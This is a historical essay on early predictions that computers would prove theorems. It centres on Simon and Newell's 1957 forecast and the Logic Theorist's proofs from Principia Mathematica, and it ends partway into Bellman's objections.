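# Early predictions of machine theorem proving and how they fared

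## What it means for a machine to prove a theorem, and how to score a forecast

Automated theorem proving is the branch of computer science that builds programs to prove mathematical statements. It dates from the mid-1950s, when a large computer had a few kilobytes of memory. In November 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. Mathematicians and computer scientists have made similar forecasts ever since. Judging these forecasts requires some logic as well as history, because "prove" has a precise meaning in this field, while "discover" is used loosely in several senses.

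### Axioms, rules and proofs

For most working mathematicians, a proof is an argument that convinces their colleagues. A machine needs a stricter definition, which logicians had developed by the early twentieth century. In their definition, a proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is either an axiom, meaning a statement taken as given, or follows from earlier lines by a rule of inference. Each rule permits a new line when earlier lines have a certain form. A theorem is the last line of any such list.

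Arithmetic gives a short example. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger, a student in Warsaw, presented a set of axioms for the integers with addition as the only operation, which Stansifer (1984), in *Presburger's Article on Integer Arithmetic*, translated into English. Among them are a + b = b + a, a + 0 = a, and "if a = b, then if a = c, then b = c". Presburger's rules include substitution (put any expression for a variable, everywhere it occurs) and detachment (from p and "if p then q", write q). That is enough to prove that 0 + a = a:

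1. a + 0 = 0 + a (the first axiom, with 0 for b)
2. If a + 0 = 0 + a, then if a + 0 = a, then 0 + a = a (the axiom about equality, by substitution)
3. If a + 0 = a, then 0 + a = a (detachment, from lines 1 and 2)
4. a + 0 = a (an axiom)
5. 0 + a = a (detachment, from lines 4 and 3)

A computer can check this proof because checking it only requires comparing strings of symbols, not understanding what a number is. But proofs written this way are long, and this one takes five lines to establish a fact that no textbook author would bother to prove. *Principia Mathematica* (1910 to 1913), by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, takes three volumes to derive mathematics from logical axioms. Its early theorems became the first test set for theorem-proving programs.

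Those early theorems belong to the propositional calculus, the logic of whole statements joined by "not", "and", "or", "implies" and "if and only if". Theorem 2.45 of *Principia*, for instance, is "if not (P or Q), then not P". There is a way to test such a statement without looking for a proof at all, which is to write out every combination of true and false for its letters:

| P | Q | P or Q | not (P or Q) | not P | if not (P or Q), then not P |
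|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | false | true |
| true | false | true | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | false | true | true | true |

The last column is true in every row, so the statement holds whatever P and Q may be. (An "if … then" statement is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false.) Each extra letter doubles the number of rows, so twenty letters need about a million, but the test always ends and gives the right answer. Logicians call such a method a decision procedure. A truth table is not itself a proof from axioms, but Davis (2001) points out in *The Early History of Automated Deduction* that the logician Emil Post in effect showed in 1921 how to convert one into a proof in *Principia*.

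Most of mathematics needs the predicate calculus, which extends the propositional calculus with "for all" and "there exists". For example, "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" is about all such numbers and the existence of primes. Given suitable axioms as premises, the predicate calculus can express all mathematical reasoning, which is why so much work on theorem proving has gone into it. Truth tables don't work for it, because "for all" may range over infinitely many things.

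### What Church and Turing ruled out

In 1928 the German mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a decision procedure for the predicate calculus. The hopes and fears about such a procedure sound much like later ones about computers. In 1921 Heinrich Behmann, a member of Hilbert's group, had imagined that it would let mathematicians delegate proving to "mathematical laborers", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*. The Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy expected that no such procedure existed and was glad of it, because with one "our activities as mathematicians would come to an end".

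Hardy was right that there is no such decision procedure. Alonzo Church in Princeton and Alan Turing in Cambridge proved this independently in 1936. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing reasoned about imaginary computing machines. For each machine, he wrote a formula of the predicate calculus that amounts to "this machine at some point prints a 0", and he showed that the formula is provable exactly when the machine does print one. A decision procedure for the calculus would therefore determine, for every machine, whether it ever prints a 0, which Turing had already shown no general method can do.

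Church took another route, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and the Church-Turing Thesis*. He had a system with finitely many axioms and a proof that no method can sort its theorems from its non-theorems. A statement A follows from those axioms exactly when "the axioms imply A" is a theorem of the predicate calculus. A decision procedure for the calculus would therefore also sort the system's theorems from its non-theorems, so no such procedure can exist.

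Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every statement of the predicate calculus that is true under all interpretations has a proof. Proofs are finite strings of symbols, so a machine can generate them one after another and will eventually find a proof of any statement that follows from the axioms. If the statement does not follow, the search may run forever. De Mol, Matiyasevich and colleagues (2025), in *Martin Davis*, call such a search a semi-decision procedure. An operator who has waited a week without an answer cannot tell whether the machine will eventually find a proof or never stop.

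Hao Wang argued in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) that people had made too much of the 1936 results, because nobody sets out to settle every question in a field and large parts of the predicate calculus do have decision procedures. The search for a proof is also bound to end if the statement is known to be a theorem, so what matters is whether it ends soon enough.

If each line of a proof could be followed by ten others, a twenty-line proof would be one of 10²⁰ candidates, and a machine that tried a million a second would need about three million years to go through them all. Programmers saw two ways to deal with this problem, and De Mol and colleagues quote Davis's slogans for them, "Simulate people" and "Use mathematical logic". The first approach relies on heuristics, rules that guide a search and often help but guarantee nothing. The second looks for better-organised procedures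 that come with a guarantee. Most of the early forecasters had a stake in one of the two approaches.

### Davis's program of 1954

The program usually credited with the first machine proof of a general statement used an approach from logic. Martin Davis, a young logician visiting the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, wrote it in the summer of 1954 for the Institute's computer, with support from the US Army. He had considered programming Alfred Tarski's decision procedure for the algebra of the real numbers but judged it too hard for a first attempt, so he chose Presburger's procedure instead.

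Presburger had shown that arithmetic with addition alone, unlike the predicate calculus as a whole, has a decision procedure. It works by removing each "there exists" in turn. For example, "there is an x such that x + x = y" becomes "y leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2", which has the same meaning but doesn't mention x. The same method handles "for all", which can be rewritten as "there is no exception". Eventually no variables remain, and you can calculate whether the resulting statement is true.

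The statement that the sum of two even numbers is even can be written as follows: for all y and z, if some u gives u + u = y and some v gives v + v = z, then some w gives w + w = y + z. The procedure first removes u, v and w, which leaves the statement that if y and z both leave remainder 0 when divided by 2, so does y + z. It then removes y and z in the same way. This is a proof rather than a calculation because it covers every pair of even numbers. There are infinitely many pairs, so adding particular ones could never establish the result.

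It was also about the limit of what the program could do. Davis, in *From Logic to Computer Science and Back*, recalled that the code filled all 5 kilobytes of memory and could handle only the simplest statements. In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that any decision procedure for this arithmetic must, in the worst case, take a time that grows as an exponential of an exponential of the statement's length, so better programming would not have made the procedure usable in general.

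According to the preface to a 1983 anthology, which Davis quotes, this "appears to be" the first computer-generated mathematical proof. Stansifer calls the program "probably" the earliest theorem prover. Simon and Newell were working on their own prover at around the same time, but these accounts mention no rival from before 1954 with a comparable claim.

### Four achievements that forecasts run together

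"Computers will prove theorems" can mean at least four things. The most modest is checking, in which a person supplies every line of a proof and a program verifies that each follows from the ones before, as with the five lines above. The work is in writing out the proof so completely, which computer scientists call formalization.

Finding a proof of a known theorem is harder than checking one, although in principle the two tasks are close. Around 1940 Turing wrote to his former teacher Max Newman that he saw no essential difference between a machine that checks proofs and one that finds them. A checker can find a proof if it is run on every possible string of symbols, but the number of strings grows too quickly for this to work in practice. Still, a programmer working on a known theorem has a large advantage, because a proof certainly exists, and the programmer may well have read it and can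 adjust the program until it succeeds.

Nobody can be sure in advance that an open conjecture has a proof within reach. The statement may be false, or its shortest proof may be far too hard to find, and the operator has no known proof to use as a guide. The standard twentieth-century example is the Robbins problem, a question about the axioms of Boolean algebra that mathematicians had failed to solve for some sixty years before a program called EQP solved it in 1996. However, people had posed the question and decided it was worth answering.

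Deciding which statements are worth proving is a separate skill from proving them. A machine can generate endless true statements, but nearly all of them will be worthless. Wang had this problem in 1958 with a program that formed propositions, tested them and kept the theorems it did not class as trivial. In an hour it tested about 14,000 propositions and stored about 1,000 theorems. His tests for triviality were too crude, and the program printed so many theorems that he did not try to analyse them.

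Later programs did better at suggesting statements, usually without proving them. Simon Colton's survey *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, from about 2002, describes Graffiti, a program that proposed inequalities between numerical properties of graphs (networks of points and lines) and discarded those that failed on a stock of examples. Its conjectures had by then prompted more than 60 papers by mathematicians. Graffiti left the proofs to people, whereas EQP found a proof for a question that people had asked.

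### Scoring a forecast

To score a forecast fairly, we need the claim in the forecaster's original words, the predicted date, and the event that would have counted as success. We also need to know whether and when that event happened, and whether the expected method brought it about.

Davis's own report on his program ends with a forecast that is easy to score. He wrote that "with equipment presently available" it would prove impracticable to program decision procedures considerably more complicated than Presburger's, and he named Tarski's. The forecast has no date, but it is limited to existing equipment, so a working program for Tarski's procedure on a 1954 computer would have refuted it, while later success on a bigger machine would not. Davis later called the remark an understatement, which seems right given how badly the simpler procedure had performed.

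Most forecasts can't be scored simply as right or wrong. A forecast without a date can never fail, only remain unfulfilled, so it deserves less credit if it comes true. One that comes true thirty years late was right about the possibility but wrong about the date. The predicted method should be scored separately, because forecasters usually based their arguments on it. Simon and Newell expected heuristic search to produce the theorem they predicted, and Simon later lamented to Colton that builders of theorem provers had largely dropped heuristics for methods guaranteed to find a proof eventually. If a machine proves the theorem by a method the forecaster dismissed, the forecast has come true but the reasons given for it have not held up.

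The wording can move the verdict by decades. Here is what happens to a claim like Simon and Newell's as one adds its words back, judged on the evidence available in 2002:

| A computer will … | Fulfilled |
|---|---|
| prove a theorem | 1954, by Davis's program |
| prove a new theorem | by 1985 at the latest, when Shang-Ching Chou reported geometry results believed to be new |
| prove an important new theorem | 1996, with the Robbins problem; 1976 if the four colour theorem counts |
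| discover and prove an important new theorem | not by 2002, in Colton's judgement |

The four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, is a doubtful example of a machine proving a theorem, because people devised the proof and a computer worked through its long list of cases.

"New" can describe either the theorem or the proof. A shorter proof of an old theorem is new mathematics of a sort, but it is not a new theorem. Colton quotes the 1958 forecast without the word "new", so a machine that arrived unaided at a theorem the Greeks knew would satisfy a literal reading of his version.

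Mathematicians judge which results are important, and they may change their minds. A result can matter because many others depend on it or because it connects subjects that seemed unrelated, and this may not be obvious at first. Colton accepted that some minor machine results of the 1990s might look important one day. The safest evidence for scoring a forecast is what people thought of the problem before the machine solved it. For example, if specialists had already spent years on it, that is good evidence that it wasn't trivial.

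"Discover" is the hardest word in the forecast to interpret. If it only means finding a proof, then "discover and prove" is redundant and the Robbins problem qualifies. Colton takes it to mean that the machine must also come up with the statement, without help from a person who already half knows the answer. He thinks this unstated requirement of autonomy is perhaps the main reason the forecast had not come true. Even on his reading, it can be unclear what counts as a discovery. In 1961 the mathematician Hurwitz found two record-breaking primes in a single session on an IBM 7090. The computer found the smaller one first, but Hurwitz read the larger one first because of the way the results were output. People still disagree about whether the smaller one was ever the largest known prime, since no human had seen it before the computer found the larger one.

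## The Logic Theorist, 1956

The main evidence for Simon and Newell's 1958 forecast was their own program, the Logic Theorist. Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, and Simon taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. O'Leary (1991), in *Principia Mathematica and the Development of Automated Theorem Proving*, counts the Logic Theorist as the first published theorem prover, because Davis had not published the results of his 1954 program.

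Newell began work on a chess program after hearing a talk by the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge in 1954, and Simon and Shaw joined him. According to *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026), they switched to geometry in October 1955. But a geometry program would have had to handle diagrams, so they soon moved on to symbolic logic, where a problem is a string of symbols. In *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957), they wrote that they had devised the Logic Theorist to learn how anyone can solve difficult problems, such as proving theorems, discovering scientific laws, playing chess and understanding English prose. According to Popular Science, their idea of a heuristic came from the mathematician George Pólya, who taught problem-solving.

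People acted out the program before a computer ran it. One evening in January 1956, Simon gathered his wife, his three children and some graduate students in a Carnegie building and gave each of them an index card. *The Primal Scene of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes his recollection that each person served as a subroutine or a piece of the program's memory. Edward Feigenbaum, then an undergraduate in Simon's class, remembered Simon announcing that month that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas. He recalled that the class looked blank.

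By May, Newell and Simon were reporting that, judging by these hand simulations, the program would prove the roughly sixty theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia*. This was an early forecast about machine proof, and unlike most later ones, it could be tested within months. The program found its first proof on a computer in August 1956, running on RAND's JOHNNIAC, which carried out about 15,000 operations a second.

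### Working backwards from the goal

The propositional calculus of *Principia* begins with one definition and five axioms. The definition makes "p implies q" an abbreviation of "not-p or q". The axioms, with the book's own numbers, are:

- 1.2: (p or p) implies p
- 1.3: q implies (p or q)
- 1.4: (p or q) implies (q or p)
- 1.5: (p or (q or r)) implies (q or (p or r))
- 1.6: (q implies r) implies ((p or q) implies (p or r))

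In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) list four rules for deriving new theorems. Substitution and detachment work as they did in Presburger's system. Replacement exchanges a connective for its definition, so "p implies q" and "not-p or q" are interchangeable. Chaining gives "a implies c" from "a implies b" and "b implies c".

Like the rules of chess, these rules determine which moves are legal but not which are good. To choose its moves, the Logic Theorist started from the goal, the statement to be proved, and looked for a known theorem that would either produce it or reduce it to something easier. It did this using four methods, applied in a fixed order.

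The first was substitution. The program looked for an axiom or stored theorem that it could turn into the goal by replacing letters with expressions. If it found one, the proof was complete. The other three methods could not finish a proof by themselves. Each replaced the goal with a subproblem whose proof would also prove the original goal.

In detachment, the program looked for a theorem of the form "A implies B" whose second half matched the goal, and then made A the new goal. For example, theorem 2.45, "not (p or q) implies not-p", matches the second half of theorem 2.16, "(p implies q) implies (not-q implies not-p)", if "p or q" replaces q. The new goal is then the first half, "p implies (p or q)", which is theorem 2.2.

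The two chaining methods worked on goals of the form "a implies c". In forward chaining, the program looked for a theorem of the form "a implies b", which left "b implies c" to be proved. In backward chaining, it looked for a theorem of the form "b implies c", which left "a implies b" to be proved.

The 1958 paper traces the program's search for a proof of "p implies p", including the steps that led nowhere. Substitution fails because no stored theorem is similar enough. Detachment finds the theorem "p implies (q or p)". Putting not-p for q gives "p implies (not-p or p)", which by the definition of "implies" is "p implies (p implies p)". The second half is the goal, but the program would then have to prove p, which is impossible because p could stand for any statement, true or false. Forward chaining succeeds. The theorem "p implies (p or p)" is already stored, so the program only has to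 prove "(p or p) implies p", which is axiom 1.2.

The program kept a list of its subproblems and applied the same four methods to each, which produced further subproblems. To limit this growth, it used a similarity test. It counted the levels of nesting, the distinct letters and the places that letters occupy on each side of an expression, and attempted a match only with theorems that had the same counts. It tried substitution in only about a tenth of the stored theorems. The test is a heuristic in the strict sense, because the theorem needed for a proof may not resemble the one being proved.

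### The proof of theorem 2.01

The first theorem of chapter 2 is "(p implies not-p) implies not-p". In words, a statement that implies its own negation is false.

The left side of this goal has one distinct letter in two places, and the right side has one letter in one place. Of the five axioms, only 1.2 fits. Axiom 1.3 has one letter in one place on the left, and the other three have at least two distinct letters on each side.

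The program then tries to make axiom 1.2 and the goal identical. The right side of the axiom is p and the right side of the goal is not-p, so not-p has to replace p throughout. That turns the left side of the axiom into "not-p or not-p", where the goal has "p implies not-p". The connectives differ, but by the definition these are the same expression, and the match is complete. Written out forwards, the proof is:

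1. (p or p) implies p (axiom 1.2)
2. (not-p or not-p) implies not-p (substitution of not-p for p)
3. (p implies not-p) implies not-p (replacement of "or" by "implies")

Working backwards saved a lot of effort here because the goal determined what to substitute for p. A program working forwards from axiom 1.2 could substitute any formula for p and would have no reason to choose not-p.

### Fifty-two theorems

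In the main experiment, the program started with the axioms and attempted the first 52 theorems of chapter 2 in the book's order. It proved 38 of them, or 73%. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45. The time rose steeply with each extra step in a proof, "perhaps exponentially" in the authors' words. The proof of theorem 2.45 took 12 minutes.

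Most of the 14 failures came from a lack of time or memory. The program worked for 23 minutes on theorem 2.31, "(p or (q or r)) implies ((p or q) or r)", which only moves a pair of brackets, and then stopped without a proof. But the authors could show that the program's methods would never prove theorem 2.13, "p or not-not-not-p", no matter how long it ran.

Accounts differ on which earlier theorems the program could use. The 1958 paper reports that it stored the theorems it proved and used them in later proofs. On Moews and Shrager's reading of the 1957 paper, it could always use every earlier theorem in the book, including those it had failed to prove. The difference matters for a theorem like 2.45, because the proof given above depends on 2.16, which both versions of the program that Moews later reran failed to prove.

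Newell and colleagues also tested the program without its stored theorems. With all the earlier theorems available, it proved 2.12, "p implies not-not-p", in about ten seconds. The proof takes one step. Substituting not-p for p in theorem 2.11, "p or not-p", gives "not-p or not-not-p", which is 2.12 by the definition of "implies". When the researchers removed everything but the axioms from its memory, the program failed to prove 2.12. After they restored one theorem, 2.03, as a hint, it succeeded, but it needed three steps and fifteen minutes.

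Giving the program more theorems did not always help, however. It took about 45 minutes to prove theorem 2.48 with all the earlier theorems in memory, because so many of them led to dead ends, but about 15 minutes with only the axioms and theorem 2.16.

The authors regarded these as results in psychology, because people also do better when problems come in a helpful order, can use hints, and can be misled by what they have just learned. The claim that the program worked as people do was weaker than these similarities suggest, and the authors were fairly open about why. They had built the program to prove theorems and had not fitted it to any data on human subjects. The resemblances they listed were qualitative, and the experiments that might have tested them in detail were still under way. They later revised the program in light of those experiments, and the work led to a more general successor,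 the General Problem Solver.

### The British Museum algorithm

To show how much the heuristics contributed, Newell, Shaw and Simon compared the program with a search that used none. They called this search the British Museum algorithm, after the idea that monkeys with typewriters would eventually reproduce every book in the museum.

This algorithm works forwards from the axioms. In each round it makes the substitutions and replacements that the rules allow, applies detachment to every pair of results that permits it, and adds anything new to the list. It then checks whether the list contains the goal and, if not, repeats the process with the longer list. It will eventually produce any theorem, so it is a very crude semi-decision procedure. Newell and colleagues estimated that their principal algorithm of this type would need hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the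 Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes.

The Logic Theorist was faster than the British Museum algorithm but, unlike it, was not guaranteed to find a proof of every theorem. The algorithm would eventually have reached theorem 2.13, which the Logic Theorist would never have proved.

The comparison is weak evidence for heuristics in general, though, because exhaustive search was such a poor alternative. The authors wrote that it was the only alternative anyone had completely specified for such tasks, but they left out truth tables, which Post's method of 1921 could turn into proofs. None of the 52 theorems contains more than three different letters, so each can be checked with a table of at most eight rows. Hao Wang, who soon proved the same theorems far faster using methods from logic, made a similar criticism of the program.

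Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, defends Newell and Simon in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?* (2011), a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. He argues that they were asking how people reason when they have to start from prescribed axioms, and that a truth table would make the problem trivial without answering that question. This is a fair defence of the program as psychology. It is less help for predicting which methods will prove new theorems, since for that purpose it doesn't matter whether a method resembles human thought.

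### Running the original code again

For almost seventy years, the only evidence for these results was the authors' reports and some archived printouts. In 2026, two researchers got versions of the original code running again.

David Moews worked on the version that Newell and Simon published in 1956. They had written it in a notation for an imaginary machine and had only simulated it by hand, so probably no computer had run it before. Moews first had to fix a routine that looped forever when it tried to replace a letter with an expression containing the same letter. The published program could report that it had found a proof but could not print it, so Moews wrote the code for printing proofs himself.

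He also ran a version from 1963, which Einar Stefferud had prepared at RAND for teaching. Moews and Shrager compare both with the original result on the same 52 theorems:

| Version | Where it ran | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| 1956, as published | modern computer, 2026 | 40 |
| 1956–57 | JOHNNIAC | 38 |
| 1963, for teaching | simulated IBM 7094, 2026 | 33, and 2 doubtful |

The figure of 38 is therefore believable. The May 1956 forecast fared less well. It was based on hand simulation of roughly the same program that Moews ran, which failed on 12 of the first 52 theorems. Moews's result should be treated with some caution, because he rewrote parts of the code and stopped the program from taking on new subproblems after about 50 attempts at substitution. A higher limit might have produced a few more proofs. All three versions failed on 2.31, the theorem about brackets.

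One of the doubtful proofs is of 2.13, the theorem that the authors had shown to be out of reach. The 1963 version printed a proof of this true theorem because Stefferud had made a mistake in the chaining rule. His rule allowed the program to take a statement that joins q and r by any connective, together with "r implies s", and replace r with s. That is valid for "or", the connective used here, but not for "if and only if": "q if and only if r" and "r implies s" do not together imply "q if and only if s". The rule could therefore also have led the program to false theorems.

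The mistake had already misled Shrager (2026). *Executable Archaeology*, an earlier account of the same project, reports a run of the 1963 code on 23 theorems and counts 16 as proved, including 2.13. Shrager spent months on the reconstruction, and the hardest part came after the program had stopped crashing. A heuristic search is expected to try steps that lead nowhere, so it was hard to tell from the output whether a failed attempt was caused by a bug. Shaw had described the same difficulty to the historian Pamela McCorduck. The run took a few seconds on a laptop, and Shrager estimates that it would have taken hours on the JOHNNIAC.

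### A shorter proof, and two letters from Russell

The program's most celebrated result lies outside the 52 theorems, which end at 2.64. For theorem 2.85 it found a shorter and more direct proof than the one Whitehead and Russell had printed. The theorem is:

((p or q) implies (p or r)) implies (p or (q implies r))

The theorem is easy to check. If p is true, then so is "p or (q implies r)", and the theorem holds. If p is false, "p or q" amounts to q and "p or r" amounts to r, so the theorem reduces to "(q implies r) implies (q implies r)". Whitehead and Russell, working from their axioms, took six steps and relied on three earlier theorems. Pratt finds their steps "arguably obscure" and thinks it quite plausible that a program could do better under the same rules. Neither of the 2026 reconstructions attempted theorem 2.85, so this result still depends on the authors' own account.

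Bertrand Russell, by then in his eighties, heard about the program from Simon, and popular accounts tend to merge his two replies. Simon first wrote on 2 October 1956 and Russell answered on 2 November, and this first exchange did not mention a better proof. BRACERS's *Record Detail for 3085* (2014), an entry in the catalogue of Russell's correspondence, lists Simon's enclosure as the 1956 report, which describes the version of the program that had run only by hand. Man Without Qualities' *Bertrand Russell* (2015) quotes Russell's reply, in which he was delighted to hear that machinery could now do *Principia* and wished that he and Whitehead had known of the possibility before they "wasted 10 years doing it by hand".

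Simon gave Russell that news in his second letter, in September 1957. He wrote that the machine had taken less than five minutes to find "a beautifully simple proof" in place of a far more complex one, and that he was not sure schoolboys should be told. Portal Site for Russellian in Japan's *プリンキピア・マテマティカ 対 コンピュータ* reproduces Russell's reply of 21 September. Russell said he was delighted by this "example of the superiority of your machine to Whitehead and me". He agreed with Simon about the schoolboys, saying they could hardly be expected to learn sums once they knew that machines did them better.

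Albert Lewis, of the Russell Editorial Project, thinks Simon missed the joke in Russell's replies. In *Problem-Solving*, his review of Simon's autobiography, he notes a "sardonic touch" in both. But one sentence in the first reply reads like a considered opinion. According to BRACERS's *Record Detail for 3086* (2004), Russell was "quite willing to believe" that a machine could do everything in deductive logic. The Logic Theorist had no bearing on whether he was right. Gödel's result already supported him if he meant finding proofs, but Church's and Turing's results contradicted him if he also meant recognising statements that have no proof.

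Newell, Shaw and Simon submitted a short note on the proof of 2.85 to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which rejected it. Moews and Shrager cite a working paper of 13 January 1958, presumably a version of this note, which lists "L. T." as first author, ahead of the three men. The reason for the rejection is unclear. One account is that the journal would not publish a proof with a computer program as co-author. Pratt traces this account to the Charles Babbage Institute and to a book by Džeroski and Todorovski. Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children* also links the rejection to the program's listing as an author. When Pratt looked in 2011, Wikipedia said the note was rejected because a new proof of an elementary theorem was not notable enough, but he could not find this claim in the book it cited.

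None of these accounts is first-hand, and an editor could easily have had both objections. The second would have been reasonable by itself, since the journal's readers were professional logicians, for whom 2.85 was trivial. In September 1957 the journal had also published a review by the logician Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, who complained that the authors' 1956 paper lacked clear definitions. Pratt thinks the journal could have accepted the note for its historical importance, as the first improvement by a computer program on a published proof, but that this importance would have been much harder to see at the time.

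### Known theorems and open problems

The program's new proof of 2.85 was for a theorem that had already been proved. Every statement that the authors gave the program came from a book that also contained a proof of it, so when the program ran out of time on 2.31, they could be sure that a proof existed and the program had failed to find it. They could not have been sure of this with an open problem.

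The order of the theorems also helped the program. Whitehead and Russell had arranged chapter 2 so that each theorem follows from earlier ones in a few steps, and the experiments with 2.12 show how much the program depended on this. Without the earlier theorems, it failed to prove 2.12 until the researchers supplied 2.03, which they could choose because they had the book in front of them. For an open problem, no one has worked out the intermediate theorems. A program would have to find them itself, and the Logic Theorist had no means of proposing theorems. It also could not have made up for this with longer proofs, because the time it needed rose steeply with each step.

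The Logic Theorist worked in the propositional calculus, which cannot express an ordinary mathematical conjecture and contains no hard open questions of the kind Simon and Newell would soon have in mind.

Simon and Newell could fairly claim that the program had found proofs in minutes by a selective search, without anyone guiding it during the run, and that one of these proofs was better than the published one. This was new in 1956, and many people would have doubted that it was possible. But it was little evidence of how long it would take a program to prove a theorem that no one had proved. Less than two months after Russell's second letter, they predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years.

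## Simon and Newell's 1958 forecast of an important new theorem

Simon and Newell made their forecast in a speech that Simon gave on 14 November 1957 at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research applies mathematics to practical planning, such as scheduling a factory's production. The society's journal printed the text in its first issue of 1958. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) describes the content as joint work, borrowing the line from Genesis that the voice was Jacob's but the hands were Esau's.

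Simon predicted that within ten years "a digital computer will discover and prove an important new ...". He also predicted that in the same period a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology, he said, would by then take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

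### The argument of the speech

Simon based his argument on a distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems, which he illustrated with management examples in passages reprinted by the blog Conversable Economist. People can state a well-structured problem explicitly and in numbers, then solve it with a known technique and a feasible amount of computing. Every other problem is ill-structured. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, is looking for words and not numbers, and someone judging a school system has only a vague goal to judge it by. For most practical problems, Simon said, no algorithm is available at all. Operations research had done more for factory managers than for boards of directors, since most of an executive's important decisions are nearer the ill-structured end of the range.

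People solve such problems using what they call judgment or intuition. Simon told his audience that researchers were now working out how people do this. He said that people use heuristics, and that a programmer could give the same heuristics to a machine. He claimed that "intuition, insight, and learning are no longer exclusive possessions of humans" because any large high-speed computer could have them with the right program.

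Simon warned that successful examples were "still very few". He described the Logic Theorist most fully. Oliver Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen had written a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. One computer designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several could play rudimentary chess. The ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, composed music using what Simon believed was the counterpoint of Palestrina. He based the four predictions on these developments and on the speed of research.

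Simon and Newell had little past progress on which to base a forecast about mathematics. Only one of the programs proved theorems, and it had found its first proof on a computer just fifteen months earlier.

Simon's speech also presented the Logic Theorist as a success on ill-structured problems, but its theorems would fit better among the well-structured ones. They are exact statements, their truth values can be written as 0 and 1, and a truth table with at most eight rows settles any of the 52 in the main experiment. The forecast concerned a different kind of problem, since finding an important new theorem is ill-structured in almost every way that Simon mentioned. No algorithm is available, and the goal is vague because nobody can write down in advance what makes a theorem important.

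Even setting importance aside, success on short proofs is little evidence that a program can find longer ones. In the earlier example of a twenty-line proof, ten different lines could follow each line. If good heuristics rule out eight of the ten, the number of candidates falls from 10²⁰ to 2²⁰, or about a million, and a machine that tries a million a second finishes in one second. With the same heuristics, a hundred-line proof still has 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, and the machine needs about forty million billion years. Newell, Shaw and Simon had already noticed that the Logic Theorist's running time rose steeply with each extra step.

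Simon could have answered that mathematicians don't search line by line either. They know many results, and one of their steps may replace hundreds of lines of formal proof. This is a good answer, but it makes success within ten years look even less likely. In Stewart's interview *Herbert A. Simon* (1994), for the magazine *Omni*, Simon said that knowledge sets experts apart, and that people usually need about ten years between their first serious exposure to a field and first world-class achievement in it. The Logic Theorist could draw on a few dozen theorems of elementary logic. None of the programs Simon listed in 1957 could have acquired a research mathematician's knowledge, so someone would first have had to invent a way to give it to them.

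### What would have counted as success

Chess was the easiest of the four predictions to score, because there was already a world champion and a procedure for replacing him. Simon named critics as the judges of the music but named no one to judge the theorem. He could have removed most of the doubt by listing a few open problems and predicting that a computer would solve one of them, but he left "important" undefined.

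The rest of the speech makes the meaning of "discover" in the forecast a little clearer. Simon said that the Logic Theorist could "discover proofs" for theorems, and he contrasted this with verifying proofs, which he considered simple. In the forecast, the computer discovers a theorem, and "prove" is a separate verb. This supports Colton's view that the machine must come up with the statement as well as the proof. But Simon sometimes used the word loosely. According to *Dangerous Thoughts . . . And Machines With Big Ideas* (1991), a review of his autobiography, he had told Russell that the program's solutions involved "genuine 'discovery'", although every theorem it had proved was already in Russell's book.

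Other readers have also distinguished between discovering a theorem and proving it. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, reviewed the four predictions for a mailing list shortly after the Robbins problem was solved. He thought the Robbins result was the closest match for the theorem prediction, but added that the program had only proved the theorem, not discovered it.

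Simon and Newell predicted that a digital computer would both discover and prove the theorem, so on a strict reading, a proof that people planned and a computer helped with by checking cases does not qualify. They did not restrict the method, so a theorem found by exhaustive search would also have counted.

The forecast was of a new theorem, so the Logic Theorist's shorter proof of an existing one, 2.85, doesn't count. Simon could hardly have meant that proof, since the program had found it before he gave the speech. The ten years ended in November 1967, or in January 1968 if counted from publication. The earliest candidate for an important new theorem, the four colour theorem, came in 1976, after both deadlines.

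A few months after the speech, Boehm (1958) made a more cautious version of the same forecast in *The new uses of the abstract*, a *Fortune* article on mathematicians. Boehm noted that computers had so far contributed little to pure mathematics beyond testing certain relationships among numbers, but wrote that it now seemed possible that "a computer someday will discover and prove a brand-new mathematical theorem".

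Boehm used the same verbs as Simon, "discover and prove", and may have taken them from the speech, but he changed nearly everything else. "Someday" sets no deadline, and "seems possible" would be true even if the event never happened. He also left out "important". Without that word, the forecast may have come true within the year, because Wang's program of 1958 produced so many theorems that probably nobody had written down all of them before, though nobody would call that a milestone in mathematics. Simon and Newell deserve some credit for taking a much greater risk than Boehm by making a claim that could turn out to be false.

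### Bellman's objections

The journal soon received a letter of complaint from Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, where Newell also held a post. Bellman was prominent in operations research and had introduced dynamic programming, a method of solving a large planning problem by breaking it into smaller ones that build on each other. *General AI and the principle of optimism*, a 2019 post on the blog Acquisition Talk, gives 20 March 1958 as the date the letter arrived.

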